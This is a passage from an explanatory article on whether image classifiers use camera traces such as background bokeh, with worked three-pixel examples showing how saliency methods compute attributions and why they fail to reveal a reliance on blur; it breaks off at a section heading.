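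Networks trained on the strongly correlated set were the most affected by camera type in the PairCams test and the worst at recognising ImageNet classes. Those trained on the weakly correlated set were the best at recognition and tended to be the least affected by camera type. The pattern was similar for a ResNet-50, a small transformer and a ConvNeXt. There was no such clear pattern in how well the networks' representations predicted the settings.

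This is the best evidence that correlations in real photographs lead networks to use camera traces. But keeping 40 topics per combination also changes which photographs of a subject remain, and that could lower recognition by itself. The researchers also strengthened the correlation for four settings together and then tested only the type of camera, so the experiment can't show what aperture contributed.

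### Reducing the sensitivity

Developers can make a network less sensitive to these traces by randomly altering its training images, which is called augmentation. Stojnić and colleagues found that adding random blur reduced sensitivity to image processing but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Combining random colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale reduced sensitivity to both.

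They also devised a fix for networks that are already trained, which adds one linear layer after the encoder. Training alternates between two steps. First, a classifier learns to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output. Then the layer is adjusted to make the classifier fail, while keeping its output close to the original representation. Although this training involved only compression, it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type.

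The table shows the effect of both methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet. Each of the three gaps is the difference in percentage points between the easier and harder versions of a distraction test, so a gap of zero would mean no distraction.

| | Recognition accuracy | JPEG gap | Resizing gap | Camera gap | Accuracy at predicting aperture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 11.9% |
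| Extra augmentation | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 11.1% |
| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.4% |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 10.5% |

Together, the methods nearly closed the JPEG gap and more than halved the camera gap, but they lowered recognition accuracy by 1.7 points. They barely reduced the trace of aperture, which stayed well above the 5.9% expected from guessing. Random blur may be poorly suited to removing a bokeh cue because it softens the object and the background together. A sharp beetle photographed against a soft hedge is still sharper than the hedge after both are blurred.

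Augmentation also improved accuracy on unusual images, for example from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. Stojnić and colleagues link these gains to weaker reliance on metadata. A simpler explanation is that training on greyscale and recoloured images prepares a network for drawings without colour.

Ramos and colleagues had earlier trained caption-based encoders with and without similar augmentation. The augmentation greatly reduced the traces of image processing, but its effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. They think the lack of strong augmentation is one of the main reasons that encoders trained on captions are so sensitive to these traces, but they note that SigLIP, which is also trained without it, encodes less about some attributes, such as compression.

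### Blur detectors inside a classifier

Networks can use blur when it helps with their task. *Deep Depth from Defocus* (2018) reports that a network trained to estimate distances in a scene did better with partly out-of-focus images than with completely sharp ones. In *Learning Photography Aesthetics with Deep CNNs* (2017), a network was trained to rate photographs on several qualities, including shallow depth of field, and its activation maps highlighted blurry regions near the main object. However, blur was directly relevant to both tasks, and neither task involved naming the object.

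Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, found signs of a blur detector in a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. The network's last layer before the class scores has 2,048 units, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns, so they looked for directions in the layer's activity, meaning mixtures of units that tend to be active together. They extracted 10,000 directions, which together reproduced the layer's activity closely enough to preserve over 99% of the network's predictions.

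They sorted these directions, which they call features, into 150 groups by similarity and examined 30 of the groups closely. They named one of those 30 "bokeh".

They also measured how much computation the network needs to produce each feature. They trained a linear readout at each of n layers to predict how strongly the feature would respond at the end of the network, and scored each readout by R², the share of the variation it could predict. For a feature scaled to a variance of 1, the complexity is

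K = 1 − (R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ²) / n

Suppose there are ten layers. If a readout can predict a feature with an R² of 0.8 from every layer, the feature's complexity is 0.2. If the R² is 0.8 from the last layer and zero from the others, the complexity is 0.92.

The bokeh group was among the simplest, along with detectors for sky, sea, lines and watermarks. Detectors for whiskers and insect legs were the most complex. So in a photograph of a beetle, the network can detect the background blur at an earlier layer than the legs.

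Fel and colleagues also estimated each feature's importance as its average contribution to the class scores. Simple features were no more important than complex ones after the first of 90 passes through the training data, but they were more important by the end. This fits the idea that networks tend to rely on simple signals, and it makes a bokeh detector a plausible source of shortcuts.

The trend across 10,000 features has many exceptions, and the researchers give no importance figure for the bokeh group, so the trend doesn't establish how important the group is. The name "bokeh" is also an interpretation. The researchers describe the group as detecting low-frequency patterns, which change slowly from one place to the next. Fog and plain walls look like that too, so the group may respond to smoothness in general rather than to the blur from a wide aperture. These findings all concern one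 network.

### Depth of field in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found related features in the transformer DINOv2, which represents each patch of an image by a list of numbers called a token and updates the tokens layer by layer. For *Into the Rabbit Hull*, they trained a second network to describe each token using at most about eight of 32,000 recurring patterns, or concepts.

They then looked at which concepts matter when another program uses DINOv2 to estimate distances. To find out what the 100 most important concepts respond to, they removed particular clues from images, for example by blurring away shadows or keeping only sharp edges. The concepts formed three main groups, which respond to perspective lines, shadows, and abrupt changes in the amount of fine detail, such as the border between a crisp object and a soft background. The researchers liken the third group to the bokeh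 features of the 2024 study.

The other finding concerns register tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that transformers repurpose some patch tokens in uninformative background areas for internal computations, which leaves stray bright spots in maps of the network's activity. To fix this, they gave the network a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes registers as empty placeholders where the network can do these computations without altering the patch tokens.

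The version of DINOv2 in the concept study has four registers alongside 256 patch tokens. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts that are active only in the registers. These concepts respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting style and motion blur. They write that some also "appear sensitive" to camera properties such as depth of field.

If that is right, DINOv2 holds some of its information about blur in tokens that have no position in the image. A heat map of patch token activity would not show that information, even if the network responded strongly to blur.

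But the study doesn't connect either finding to object recognition. The concepts that respond to changes in detail came from the depth task. Classification relied largely on other concepts, including "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere except on the object. The study interpreted the register concepts by looking at example images, without testing how switching one off affects a class score.

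### Adding bokeh to photographs

The most direct test is to change the blur and see whether the classifier's prediction changes. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) did this with 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs in *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network*. Existing collections of matched sharp and blurred photographs had no class labels, so they used a program to create the blur. The program takes a photograph and an estimate of the distance to each point, and blurs the parts that would be out of focus. They had trained it on pairs of sharp and blurred photographs from Ignatov and colleagues.

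| Classifier | Original photographs | With added bokeh | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.3% | 86.4% | −5.9 |
| VGG | 89.0% | 80.7% | −8.3 |
| DenseNet | 94.6% | 88.5% | −6.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88.5% | 79.7% | −8.8 |

Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, which Huang and colleagues call a minor effect. The drop shows that realistic bokeh can change a classifier's answers, but we can learn little from it about whether classifiers treat bokeh as evidence for particular labels, because such a cue should help some classes and hurt others. Huang and colleagues report only the totals, so every class could have lost 7 points, or half could have gained 5 while the rest lost 19.

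The fall also has more ordinary explanations. Blurring the background removes scenery that classifiers use, such as the twigs around a bird. Errors in the distance estimates can blur part of the object. Many of the original photographs probably had blurred backgrounds already, so the program would have added little of the cue it was supposed to test.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues made small changes to the distance estimates so that the resulting blur would increase a particular network's error. The changes reduced the accuracy of all four classifiers to below 10%, even when limited to the background. Photographs altered to fool ResNet-50 also lowered VGG's accuracy to about 70%, compared with 81% for ordinary bokeh. These are worst cases found by a search with full access to the network. They show that someone could hide an attack in natural-looking blur, which is different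 from a classifier learning to associate blurred backgrounds with insects.

### What is missing

None of this research has shown that ordinary bokeh pushes a classifier towards a particular class. The earlier steps in the argument have better evidence. Camera settings vary with subject matter, and the camera interferes more with networks trained on photographs where the two are more closely correlated. At least one standard classifier has features that respond to something like bokeh. Networks also learn to depend on background blur when researchers add it to the training images of one class, and saliency maps fail to show this dependence.

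To settle whether a classifier uses background blur as a cue, researchers would have to change only the blur and record the scores for every class, not just the correct one. If blur is a cue for "beetle", blurring the background of a truck photo should raise the "beetle" score more than the scores for classes that photographers usually shoot in full focus. Many of the methods needed for this test already exist. For example, *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) describes a way to use distance information to refocus a photograph on the near or far part of a scene.

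No one has run such a test, but bokeh probably shifts some scores slightly, especially when the object is small or unclear. We don't yet have good grounds for saying that a classifier got its answer for a particular photograph from the blur.

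## How saliency maps are computed

Every attribution method starts from a trained network, an image and a class whose score the map should explain. The methods differ in what the numbers in the map measure, and the differences are easiest to see on a classifier small enough to work out by hand.

### A classifier with three pixels

Suppose an image has only three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Pixels a and b lie on a beetle's shell, and pixel h lies on the hedge behind it. The score for "beetle" is

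S = min(1, a + b) + 0.5 × h

The shell can add at most 1 to the score, however bright it is. Scores in real networks level off in a similar way, which researchers call saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a photograph fading in from black while the network's score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes.

In the example image, a = 0.9, b = 0.6 and h = 0.4. The shell pixels add up to 1.5, which the formula cuts to 1, and the hedge adds 0.2. The score is therefore 1.2.

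### The plain gradient

The gradient has one value per pixel, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a saliency map. They reasoned that in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. For small changes to any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model with the gradient as its weights.

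A colour photograph has three values per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest slope and ignored its sign:

M = max over red, green and blue of |∂S/∂x|

The calculation takes one backward pass through the network (backpropagation), which starts at the score and computes the slopes layer by layer back to the pixels. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights.

In the example, making a or b slightly brighter or darker does not change the score, because the shell is already well above its limit. The gradients for a, b and h are 0, 0 and 0.5. A map of them would highlight only the hedge, although the shell supplies 1.0 of the 1.2 points. The gradient correctly shows which pixels would change the score if altered slightly, but developers usually want to know where the score came from.

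### Gradient times input

Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value gives x × ∂S/∂x. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input were zero. The estimate is 0 for each of the two shell pixels and 0.2 for the hedge pixel. The hedge estimate is exact because the slope is the same at every brightness. The shell estimates are wrong for a change to black because the slope is zero only near the current image.

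*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference between the gradient and gradient times input with two investments. The first returns 1.05 times the money put in, and the second returns 10 times. Someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000. The gradient is higher for the second investment, where an extra dollar would return more. Gradient times input is higher for the first, which produced $105,000 of the total.

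If black has the value 0, the multiplication always gives a black pixel a score of 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises the ball perfectly. The maps also look sharper than plain gradients, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph.

### SmoothGrad

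Gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that slopes fluctuate over tiny distances, and checked this by moving gradually from one image to another that looked identical to a person. The slopes for a single pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy was to add random noise to n copies of the image, compute a map for each copy and average the maps:

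SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. The resulting map measures the classifier's average sensitivity to each pixel across images close to the original.

Averaging removes speckle, but most of the noisy copies may still lie on a flat stretch of the function. With 15% noise, the shell pixels in the example fall below their limit in only about one copy in a hundred, so the averaged gradients are roughly 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5. Noise can also produce impossible images. Pixel a would be brighter than white in about a quarter of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range values.

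Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps for comparison, so they judged their own maps by eye. One criterion was whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. An accurate map of a classifier that relies on the background would fail that test.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by collecting slopes along a whole path instead of at one point. The path starts at a reference image x′, which stands for "nothing here" and is often black, and blends steadily into the real image x:

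IG = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x dα

Here α is the share of the real image in the blend. In practice, a program computes the gradients at 20 to 300 evenly spaced blends, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the reference.

With a black reference, the blended pixels in the example are 0.9α, 0.6α and 0.4α. The shell reaches its limit when 1.5α = 1, at α = 2/3. Its slope is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average slope is 2/3. Pixel a gets 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, pixel b gets 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and the hedge gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

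These add up to 1.2, which is the score of the image minus the score of the black reference. This always holds for integrated gradients:

sum of all attributions = S(x) − S(x′)

Under this rule, the numbers are shares of a definite total, and developers can check whether they used enough steps. The rule doesn't determine how to divide that total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, switches pixels from black to their real values one at a time and averages each pixel's effect over every possible order. It gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0.2, which also add up to 1.2.

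Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one division over the other is somewhat subjective, but they defend the straight path because it treats interchangeable pixels alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove that the method is unique under several other sets of conditions, so the case for it depends on whether one accepts those conditions.

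### The reference image

Integrated gradients explain the difference between an image's score and a reference image's score, so the map depends on the reference. In the example, a white image scores 1.5, which is 0.3 more than the beetle image. On the path from white, the shell pixels never add up to less than 1.5, so their slopes stay at zero. The shell disappears from the map because both of its pixels get an attribution of 0. The hedge gets −0.3, counting against "beetle" because it is darker than white. This map correctly explains why the beetle image scores lower than white, just as the earlier map correctly explains why it scores higher than black.

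Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the reference for object recognition because it contains no objects and usually scores near zero. But any pixel that matches the reference gets an attribution of zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares black with several alternatives and shows a map for "killer whale" that leaves out the black parts of the whale.

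| Reference image | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Black, or any single colour | Pixels of that colour get zero |
| The image with each pixel as far as possible from its real value | It carries a lot of information about the original, so it doesn't represent absence |
| A blurred copy of the image | Fine detail gets more weight, and pixels that resemble their neighbours get less |
| Random noise | Pixels that match the noise by chance get almost nothing, unless the program averages over many references |
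| Many training photographs, with the results averaged | The sum takes more samples to settle |

The article draws no conclusion about which is best. The drawback of the blurred copy matters especially for bokeh, because blurring hardly changes a background that is already out of focus.

### Occlusion

Occlusion requires no gradients. A program covers part of the image, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls:

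occlusion = S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the occlusion method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether a classifier locates the object or just uses its surroundings. They moved a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top answer became "tennis ball".

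In the example, turning pixel a black leaves a shell total of 0.6, which lowers the score by 0.4. Turning b black leaves 0.9 and lowers the score by 0.1, and turning the hedge pixel black lowers it by 0.2. But covering a and b together lowers the score by 1.0, twice the sum of their separate effects, because each partly makes up for the loss of the other. The map therefore depends on the size of the patch. Ancona and colleagues tried grey patches of several sizes on one photograph, and only the bigger ones produced a map centred on the main subject.

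The patch colour is also a kind of reference image. If the patch is mid-grey (0.5) instead of black, covering either shell pixel leaves the score unchanged, and covering the hedge pixel raises it by 0.05.

Occlusion covers part of the image and measures the actual change in the model's output. In *Lecture 20* of a university course, Krishna and Kamath (2026) give the example of an elephant whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.75 when part of the picture is masked. They warn that masked images differ from anything in the training data, which may itself affect the model. Occlusion is also slow. Covering each pixel of a 224×224 image separately takes 50,176 runs of the network, compared with a few hundred at most for integrated gradients.

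### Why the methods disagree

The table collects the results for the three-pixel image.

| Method | Shell pixel a | Shell pixel b | Hedge pixel h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, white reference | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Occlusion with black | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Occlusion with mid-grey | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

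We know this function completely, and every number in the table is correct. With black as the reference, integrated gradients still rank b above the hedge, but occlusion ranks b below it.

Ancona and colleagues proved that a group of methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and single-pixel occlusion, can match the effect of removing every possible set of pixels only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same answer. The example shows why a nonlinear model rules this out. To match the effect of removing each pixel alone, a map must assign 0.4 to a and 0.1 to b. Those numbers add up to 0.5, but they would have to add up to 1 to match the effect of removing both pixels.

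Which method is better depends on the purpose. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from a handwritten zero in the order that each map ranked them. The occlusion ranking lowered the classifier's score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the ranking from integrated gradients lowered it more.

### Guided backpropagation

Most networks contain many ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU blocks the backward signal if its input was negative when the network processed the image. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, a variant that also blocks the backward signal wherever that signal is negative. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as combining these two kinds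 of masking. The resulting maps are crisp and show fine patterns that helped activate the units.

The cost of discarding negative signals is that the result is no longer the slope of the score. It can even depend on how a network computes its answer. Here are two ways to build the shell's part of the example, min(1, a + b), from ReLUs:

Network A: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

Network B: ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

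With the hedge term added, both networks give the same score to every image. For the example image, the ReLU in network A is inactive, so guided backpropagation gives 0, 0 and 0.5. In network B, both ReLUs are active and send back +1 and −1, which would sum to zero in ordinary backpropagation. Guided backpropagation deletes the −1 and gives 1, 1 and 0.5.

The two networks give the same output for every image, yet a developer would conclude that one relies on the hedge and the other mainly on the shell. For this reason, Sundararajan and colleagues argue that networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion meet that condition.

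### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer. A basic version of their rule is

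Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ × (xᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ xⱼwⱼₖ)

Here Rₖ is the share that unit k has received, xᵢ is the output of unit i in the layer below, and wᵢₖ is the weight between them. The fraction is unit i's part of k's total input from that layer. Positive results count as evidence for the class and negative ones as evidence against it.

For network A, this rule gives the hedge all 1.2 points, because the inactive ReLU contributes nothing. For network B, it gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the same as integrated gradients with a black baseline. Both sets of numbers add up to the score, so we can't use the sum to tell which is more useful.

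Another version assigns part of the score to constants in the network, such as the 1 in network A. It gives 0, 0 and 0.2 for both networks, the same values as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods always agree when ReLUs are the only nonlinear units.

Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. An LRP map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. Hegazy explains in *Chapter 6* of an online text on interpretability that practitioners often use different rules in lower and upper layers, and that they choose the combination by experience.

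### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a convolutional network's internal grids instead of the pixels. Each layer contains many channels, and each channel is a grid that records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, where channels tend to respond to meaningful patterns but still retain information about position.

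The program first computes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of channel k, and averages these slopes into one weight for the whole channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Aₖ(i, j) is the channel's activity at row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The program then adds up the channels according to their weights and turns negative totals into zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j) )

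Suppose a channel for shells has a weight of 0.5 for "beetle" and a channel for leaves has a weight of −0.2. A cell with shell activity 4 and leaf activity 1 gets 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell over a hedge, with shell activity 0 and leaf activity 3, gets −0.6, which the method sets to 0. The hedge then looks the same on the map as a region with no influence, although it lowers the score for "beetle". Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects.

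The Grad-CAM map shows roughly where the patterns that support a class appear. It is much coarser than a gradient map. For the VGG network, it has 14 × 14 cells, each corresponding to a square 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. But Grad-CAM distinguishes classes well. In a picture of a cat and a dog, its maps for the two animals highlight different places, whereas the guided backpropagation maps look nearly the same.

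### Choices behind a published map

A saliency map depends on more than the method used to compute it. Whoever makes the map also chooses which class to explain, which need not be the correct class or the one the model predicted, and whether to use that class's raw score or its probability. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, so the score and the probability can produce different maps.

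The next step is to combine each pixel's three colour attributions into one value. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes the absolute value of the sum. If a pixel has attributions of +0.5 for red, −0.5 for blue and 0 for green, the first method gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.

Dropping the gradient's sign hides whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it, but keeping the sign can also confuse readers. Smilkov and colleagues note that the gradient for a ball may be positive when the ball is white on a dark background and negative when it is dark on a bright one. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, but that signs were informative for handwritten digits that are always white.

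A few pixels often have far larger values than the rest, which can make the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile. Software also commonly stretches each map to fill the colour scale, so a map whose largest value is 0.001 can look as vivid as one whose largest value is 0.5. The meaning of the colours also varies. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks strong evidence in the Grad-CAM maps, but blue marks it in the occlusion maps beside them.

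Finally, software enlarges a coarse map to the size of the photograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring cells. The smooth outlines of a Grad-CAM highlight come from this step and don't trace anything the network detected.

### Where, but not what

Each of these maps shows how much each region of the image affected the score, but not which property of the region mattered, such as its colour, texture or sharpness. Hegazy gives the example of a network with a detector for fur texture. A saliency map can show that the furry region matters, but not that the detector responds to its texture.

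A saliency map with one value per region can be identical for two classifiers that respond to different properties of the region. Suppose a patch of hedge has two pixels, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. One classifier responds to the patch's average brightness, (p + q)/2, and the other to its contrast, |p − q|. Both give the patch a score of 0.4 and a black patch a score of 0. Covering the patch with black therefore lowers both scores by 0.4, and integrated gradients with a black baseline also assign the patch a total of 0.4 in both cases.

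The values for the individual pixels do differ, at 0.3 and 0.1 for the brightness classifier and 0.6 and −0.2 for the contrast classifier. But someone would have to recognise contrast from a pattern of positive and negative numbers, and taking absolute values or smoothing the map would obscure that pattern.

Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't address how input features interact or what logic the network applies to them. If a map highlights the hedge behind a beetle, the classifier may be responding to green, to leaves or to the softness of the blur. A developer has to change each property separately to find out which.

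## Why saliency maps miss a background blur

Background blur is especially difficult for a saliency map to show because it is a lack of detail and because it is a relation between pixels. A region looks blurred when neighbouring pixels have similar values, so no single pixel is blurred or sharp on its own.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier computes its score for "beetle" from just two neighbouring background pixels, with brightnesses a and b:

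S = 2 − 5(a − b)²

This classifier is simpler than any real one, but it depends only on blur. A sharp background with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 scores 2 − 5 × 0.8² = −1.2. If blurring evens the pixels out to 0.5 each, the score rises to 2. A useful map of the blurred image would therefore highlight both pixels.

The gradient is −10(a − b) for a and 10(a − b) for b, so both slopes are zero when the pixels match, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients with a black baseline also give zero, because every blend of the black image and the blurred one is a uniform grey, where the slopes are zero. Both images score 2, so there is no score difference to divide between the pixels.

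| Method | Blurred background (a, b) | Sharp background (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0, 0 | −8, 8 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | −7.2, 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0, 0 | −3.6, 0.4 |

These maps highlight the background only when it is sharp. Most of the correctly classified beetles were photographed against blurred backgrounds, so a developer who inspected those images would see no highlighting in the background.

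Occluding both pixels with any single colour leaves the score at 2, and so does blurring them again. Covering only one with black lowers the score to 0.75, because black next to grey makes an edge. Small patches could therefore reveal this cue, but only by adding the detail whose absence raises the score.

Swapping in the sharp background makes the dependence obvious, because the score falls by 3.2. Integrated gradients also reveal it when the sharp image is the reference. On the path from sharp to blurred, the score's average slope is −4 with respect to a, which falls by 0.4, and 4 with respect to b, which rises by 0.4. Each pixel therefore gets an attribution of 1.6, for a total of 3.2. But a developer would have to suspect blur already to choose that reference.

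Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) report a related limit in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*. They analysed saliency methods on datasets whose labels follow from logical rules, so they knew which inputs each answer required. None of the methods captured all the necessary information in every scenario.

### Where real networks differ

The zeros in the table are exact because the two pixels are equal. A real out-of-focus hedge still varies slightly in brightness, and a real network combines thousands of pixels. With a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, the slopes in the example are −1 and 1, an eighth as steep as for the sharp background, so the hedge could look faint beside a beetle with steeper slopes.

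A real network may also score a black image quite differently from a blurred hedge. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would then assign some attribution to the background, but the map would not separate the effect of the blur from the effects of the hedge's colour and brightness.

Grad-CAM could do better because it uses the activity of internal channels and doesn't need slopes at the pixels. Suppose a network has a smoothness channel with a value of 3.2 for the blurred background and 0 for the sharp one, and the score is this value minus 1.2. The channel's weight is then 1, so Grad-CAM gives the blurred background 1 × 3.2 = 3.2 and highlights it.

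Another network could produce the same scores with a fine-detail channel whose value is 0 for the blurred background and 3.2 for the sharp one. The score would be 2 minus this value, so the channel's weight would be −1. Grad-CAM would then give the blurred background −1 × 0 = 0 and the sharp one −3.2. Because Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0, the background would not appear on the map in either case.

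Fel and colleagues found bokeh features in a ResNet-50, which suggests that some real networks contain something like a smoothness channel. Even in such a network, a Grad-CAM map would highlight the background without showing that blur was the reason.

### Planting a tag, stripes and a blur

To test saliency maps on trained networks, researchers need to know what each network relies on. For this reason, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues in the training images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. Their models were a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50.

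They gave the images of one class a cue that no other class had: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The blur was Gaussian, which averages each pixel with its neighbours and weights the nearest ones most. Real bokeh differs because its strength depends on distance.

The researchers then checked that each model had learned to use its cue. They took images without the cue that the model did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class, which they call the spurious score. A model with a score above 0.85 counted as "spurious", meaning that it relied on the cue. A model counted as "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

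With both kinds of model available, they could compare maps in three ways.

| Measure | What it compares | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection (K-SSD) | The spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and a mask of the cue | The map shows the cue |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | Both models' maps of an image without the cue | The map gives no warning of the problem |
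| False alarm (FAM) | Both models' maps of an image with the cue | The normal model appears to rely on the cue too |

They scored each comparison with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Following earlier work, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The next table shows how closely the spurious models' maps matched the mask of the cue (K-SSD).

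| Task and cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knees, tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, blur | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dogs, tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, blur | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

For the tag, similarity was moderate to high in most cases, and the stripes gave similar results. For blur, it was weak or worse in every case, even though the blur models had passed the same test of reliance on the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm reliance on a visible cue if the developer already suspects the cue, inspects images that contain it and computes the map for the right class. For blur, the maps were unreliable even under those conditions.

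The maps also helped little when the inspected images did not contain the cue. For guided backpropagation, the CCM scores were 0.64 to 0.75 for the tag and blur, so the spurious and normal models had fairly similar maps. The other methods scored only 0.22 to 0.42, but these larger differences may not indicate a spurious model, because two normal models trained from different random weights may also produce different maps. A developer also usually has no normal model for comparison.

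The saliency maps were less useful for detecting reliance on the tag than they seemed, because the normal models' maps also resembled the tag's mask. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for spurious ones. Across all tasks and methods, the normal models scored between 0.41 and 0.81, so a bright tag on the map was poor evidence that the model relied on the tag.

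There is also reason to doubt the exact blur figures. The appendix contains another set of scores for the hand X-rays, in which the similarity between the blur models' maps and the correct map ranges from 0.49 to 0.92. The two sets roughly agree for the tag but not for blur. Adebayo and colleagues base their conclusion on the low figures and don't explain the discrepancy.

The shape of the mask could also matter, because a tag is small and compact while a blurred background covers much of the picture. A speckled map could have most of its total saliency on the background and still look unlike a solid mask.

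### Methods that don't need a location

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures whether a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. The user collects example images of the concept, and a linear classifier learns to separate them from other images by their activity in one layer of the network. The classifier gives a direction in that layer's activity, and TCAV checks whether moving in that direction raises the class score.

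TCAV doesn't need to locate a blur in the image, so it could in principle succeed where the saliency maps had failed. When the researchers included the spurious cues among the concepts they tested, TCAV detected the tag and stripes but struggled with blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they could not distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones for any cue.

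Influence functions gave a more mixed result. They rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a given test image. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the model was spurious. This held for all three cues, including blur. But the top-ranked images were also more likely to belong to the test image's class, which a developer could easily take as a sign that the model worked well.

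### What the similarity scores measure

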